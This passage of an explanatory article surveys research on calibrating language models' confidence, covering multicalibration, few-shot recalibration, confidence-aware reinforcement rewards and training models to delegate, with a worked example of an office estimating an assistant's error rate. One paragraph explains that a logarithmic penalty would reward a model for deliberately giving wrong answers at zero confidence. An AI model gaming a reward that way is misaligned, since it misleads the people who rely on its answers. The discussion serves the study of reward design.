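The 100 receipts are the only foreign-currency answers still at 80%. Half of them are wrong, so their value is 0.1 × 0.30² = 0.009, the highest remaining, and the algorithm lowers them to 50%. The last update lowers the other receipts to 74%. Each update reduces the Brier score by its value, so the score falls from 0.160 to 0.140. The office never listed "foreign-currency receipts" as a group, but the algorithm found the problem because two listed groups overlapped.

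The algorithm cannot correct answers that belong to no group, and adding a group doesn't always help. Fedorova and colleagues construct a case in which adding a group that contains every question makes the result worse. The first update raises the model's confidence in some answers from 20% to 80%, the same confidence as another set of answers. The algorithm then cannot separate questions the model always gets right from questions it always gets wrong.

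Small groups are also a problem, because accuracy measured on a few answers is mostly luck. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024), an early application of the method to language models, shows this problem. Averaged over 16 subject areas of MMLU, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.091 before correction. A single correction much like Platt scaling reduced it to 0.027, but the basic multicalibration algorithm reduced it only to 0.041. Detommaso and colleagues then changed the algorithm to update larger sets of answers at once and to stop when the score on separate answers no longer improved. This reduced the gap to 0.023, only slightly better than the single correction.

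Correcting confidence separately for each topic matters more for the worst topics. Fedorova and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on PopQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers correctly only 21% of the time. On the worst topic, the typical error was about 86 percentage points before correction, 66 after a single correction and 30 after topic-by-topic correction (the square roots of squared gaps of 0.748, 0.436 and 0.090). Even topic-by-topic correction left one topic badly calibrated, although some of the remaining gap may be noise.

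Fedorova and colleagues also grouped answers by how the model had reasoned. Another model read each chain of reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the reasoning expressed uncertainty or seriously considered several answers. Corrections based on these groups, without any information about topics, reduced the squared gap on the worst PopQA topic to 0.192. On MMLU, they did about as well as corrections based on topic groups.

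These cues may carry over to new skills better than topics do, because a sign of uncertainty can mean much the same in nutrition as in computer security. Fedorova and colleagues report that corrections using these cues transferred well to other question sets, though each worked best on its own set. But the cues require readable reasoning from an attempt at the task, so they can't help someone decide whether to start it.

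### Adjusting to a new skill from a few examples

An office rarely has hundreds of marked answers for a task it has just begun. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, tried to infer how to correct a model's confidence from questions without answers. They trained a second model on 20,000 artificial mixtures of subjects, such as 80% biology and 20% history. This model read 20 questions from a mixture and predicted how often the main model would be right when its confidence was above each threshold.

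For Google's PaLM2-Large, the average ECE on mixtures of exam subjects was 0.063 both without correction and with one temperature for all subjects. The new method reduced it to 0.053. Fitting a temperature to the same 20 questions with their answers gave 0.079, worse than no correction, evidently because 20 examples are too few to fit a correction from scratch.

Li and colleagues also tested domains absent from the training data. In 74% of mixtures of these new domains, their method found a threshold above which at least 90% of answers were right, compared with 75% of mixtures of familiar ones. Every domain involved the same task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but the languages and kinds of text differed. The result therefore shows transfer to new material more than to new skills.

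A recent successor, *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026), uses a few examples with answers. Prompts commonly include such examples to show a model what to do. The method also uses them to test the model, by recording which label it would give each example before it reads the correct one. A separate network then takes five numbers for each example, including the model's confidence and whether its previous guess was right, and estimates the chance that the model's next answer is right.

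Dhar and colleagues trained this network on three language models and ten tasks, then applied it unchanged to four other models and eight other tasks, including medical questions and choosing software tools. Average ECE fell from 12.2% to 4.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 18.3% to 6.1% for the small model Phi-4-mini. The network needs only a short record because it learned how to interpret such records from other tasks. This is better evidence of transfer between skills than the older result, but the method works only for tasks with a fixed set of labels and models whose token probabilities are available.

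Other methods need no marked answers. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) trains a model's stated confidence to match its P(True) whenever the type of incoming question changes, and reports 56% to 78% lower ECE for four small models in four domains. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) corrects one model by comparing it with another that is already roughly calibrated. Both methods depend on a second signal being reliable on the new skill, which the user can't check without marked answers.

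*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) shows how badly a signal can fail on unfamiliar material. It trained a probe to detect when a video model has seen enough of a clip to answer a question. The probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.10 to 0.14 on familiar material but 0.81 on an outside benchmark, where only 14% of its predictions were correct. Choosing a new threshold using labeled examples raised accuracy to 87%, but reversing every prediction would have given 86%, so the improvement is little evidence that the probe still detected anything useful.

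### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can make a model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, while outside corrections can do so only if they add information, such as group membership. Developers commonly teach models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, training reinforces a lucky guess as much as an answer the model knew.

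Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

Reward = c − (s − c)²

Here s is the stated confidence, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when s equals p, where it is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating p as its confidence.

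Not every penalty has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average at an honest 50% confidence. The model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would score 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then tested it on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

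| | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for accurate confidence too | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward almost eliminated calibration error (ECE) on the trained task with little loss of accuracy. It also raised AUROC on the other tasks from chance level to 0.68, so the model had done more than lower all its confidence estimates. But its ECE on those tasks was still 0.21, seven times as high as on the trained task. A user applying this model to a new skill would get better warnings of failure than before but couldn't take its percentages literally.

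Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other tasks. A version first trained to imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty was better calibrated on other tasks (ECE 0.18), but it answered 43.8% of the questions in those tasks correctly, compared with 50.9% without the imitation stage. Asking the ordinary reasoning model to analyse its uncertainty, without the new reward, lowered its ECE on other tasks only from 0.46 to 0.39.

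### Training a model to delegate

In those experiments, the confidence came after the answer. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or delegate it. They let each model attempt every problem five times and labelled the problem "solve" or "delegate" according to the results. They then trained some models to imitate the labels and others by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a decision that matched the label and −1 for one that did not.

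Training the models to imitate the labels made them worse at solving the problems. On average, they kept only 34% of their former performance in mathematics and 20% in science, and OLMo2-7B kept 2% in mathematics. A model's decision to solve a problem might have been right before training and wrong afterwards. A model therefore needs to be tested again after any training on self-prediction, because its earlier results may reflect abilities it no longer has.

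Reinforcement learning largely avoided this problem, and average performance rose slightly. When the researchers repeated the five attempts on mathematics and programming problems, 4.5% of the labels changed, close to the 5.4% expected from chance alone.

The table shows how well the decisions matched the retrained models' abilities, using the same score as in the earlier tests of these models, where 1 is perfect.

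| Model | Trained to delegate on | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Nothing | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Science | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | Nothing | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B | Science | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

In every transfer test, the trained model did better than the untrained one, and training on science helped with mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. The models became more cautious, but still not cautious enough. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, chose to attempt 83% to 87% of the programming problems but solved about 57% on a single try.

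Much of the gain in mathematics came from recognising the general difficulty of a problem. The test combined school arithmetic, harder exercises and contest questions. When Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions within each of these sets, the score fell by only 3 to 10 points, compared with a total gain of about 27 for Qwen3-1.7B. It is useful to know how often to delegate contest problems, but the user still can't tell from that which ones the model will fail.

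The researchers also checked whether the models had learned about themselves or only about what is hard for any model. They gave another small model, OLMoE, each programming problem 32 times. After controlling for OLMoE's success rates, the Qwen models' decisions still correlated with their own success rates, at 0.22 to 0.32. This suggests some self-knowledge, but OLMoE is only one comparison model, from a different family. A model more like the Qwen models might have explained more of the correlation.

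### Training on questions about the model's own behaviour

Zeng and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the nine kinds of self-prediction mentioned earlier. In one example from their evaluation, adding a short misleading statement to a school mathematics problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, yet both models predicted that their answers would stay the same.

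The skill score is the score of the model's predictions minus the score of a simple rule, such as always predicting the model's average success rate. Suppose a model's success rate is 90% on half the questions and 50% on the rest, and a prediction's score is 1 minus its squared difference from the success rate. Always predicting 70% scores 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, so even perfect predictions would have a skill score of only 0.04. A small skill score can therefore mean a large improvement over the simple rule when success rates vary little.

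To create training data, Zeng and colleagues had a language model propose edits to questions from about 100 datasets, then ran the target model to see which edits changed its answers. Training on a mixture of prediction types produced the overall gains mentioned earlier, on datasets the models hadn't trained on. Training on a single type had uneven effects on the others. Training on long conversations improved Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b on the standard test but made Qwen3-8B worse at it.

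The training used a record of how each model behaved before training. Updating that record during training made no significant difference, which suggests that the models' behaviour had changed little. But after both models had trained on this kind of question, Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. The results also don't show whether a model that learns to predict its accuracy on one skill can predict its accuracy on another.

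### Choosing a method for a new task

Suppose the accounting office wants its assistant to read handwritten delivery notes. To estimate how often the assistant will fail, the office can ask it, look up results for similar models, or test it. The office could also correct the assistant's confidence estimates or retrain it to make better ones.

| Method | Cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model | One question | The model is overconfident or doesn't know its weak skills |
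| Results of similar models | A search, or running the task on several models | Nobody has tested the task, or this model differs from the others |
| Small marked test | Marking some tens of real cases | The cases are unrepresentative, serious errors are rare, or the model changes |
| Correct the confidence | Usually a few hundred marked answers | The task changes, or confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones |
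| Train the model | Many marked attempts and access to the model | Training changes its abilities, or the gain doesn't carry over |

Other models' results are worth trying first, because they predicted a model's weak exam subjects much better than its own forecasts did. Even results from a rather different model can help. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues tried delegating the programming problems on which OLMoE did worst, matching the number that the trained Qwen models delegated. This rule scored 0.52 to 0.58, well above the untrained models' own choices but below the trained models'. It also required generating 32 solutions to every problem with OLMoE and knowing a suitable number of problems to delegate.

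Published results can still mislead the office about its own delivery notes. A model's score on neatly scanned forms is weak evidence of how well it will read notes carried in a driver's pocket all day. Models can also differ widely on a skill of this kind, as two leading ones did on Google's visual problems.

A test on the office's own notes avoids both problems if the sample includes the creased and hurried ones in their usual proportion. The office can also combine the test with what it knows about other models:

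Estimated error rate = (m × r + k) / (m + n)

Here r is the error rate of similar models, m is the number of test cases that their record counts as, and k is the number of errors in the office's own n cases. Suppose similar models misread 20% of such notes and the office counts that record as 20 cases. If its assistant misreads 12 of 30 notes, the estimate is (4 + 12) / 50, or 32%. Choosing m takes judgment, but m should be small if the assistant is unlike the models in the record.

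A small test is less useful for ruling out rare errors. If the assistant reads all 30 notes correctly, its true error rate could still be about 10%, because a system with that error rate would read all 30 correctly about 4% of the time. The office also has to repeat the test when the supplier updates the model.

If the office is willing to mark a few hundred notes, it could also train a small specialised model for the task. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* found that with 250 marked items, a specialised model was already more accurate than Jev at classifying financial tweets and detecting false news in Portuguese. The specialised model needed 8,000 items to match Jev on news headlines, and it didn't match Jev on judging political claims with any number of items tried.

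The clerk can't use any of these tests to identify which delivery notes the assistant has misread. That still requires a signal for each answer, and a useful one can save a lot of work. After Qwen3-1.7B learned to delegate, it sent about a fifth of its mathematics problems to a much larger model, and accuracy rose from 60% to 73%. Sending the same number of problems at random raised accuracy only to 65%.

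At an estimated error rate of 32%, the office would probably have the clerk check every note, however confident the assistant was. If the rate were 5%, checking only the notes the assistant doubted would save far more time, but the office would need to mark many more notes to learn whether the assistant doubts the ones that contain errors.
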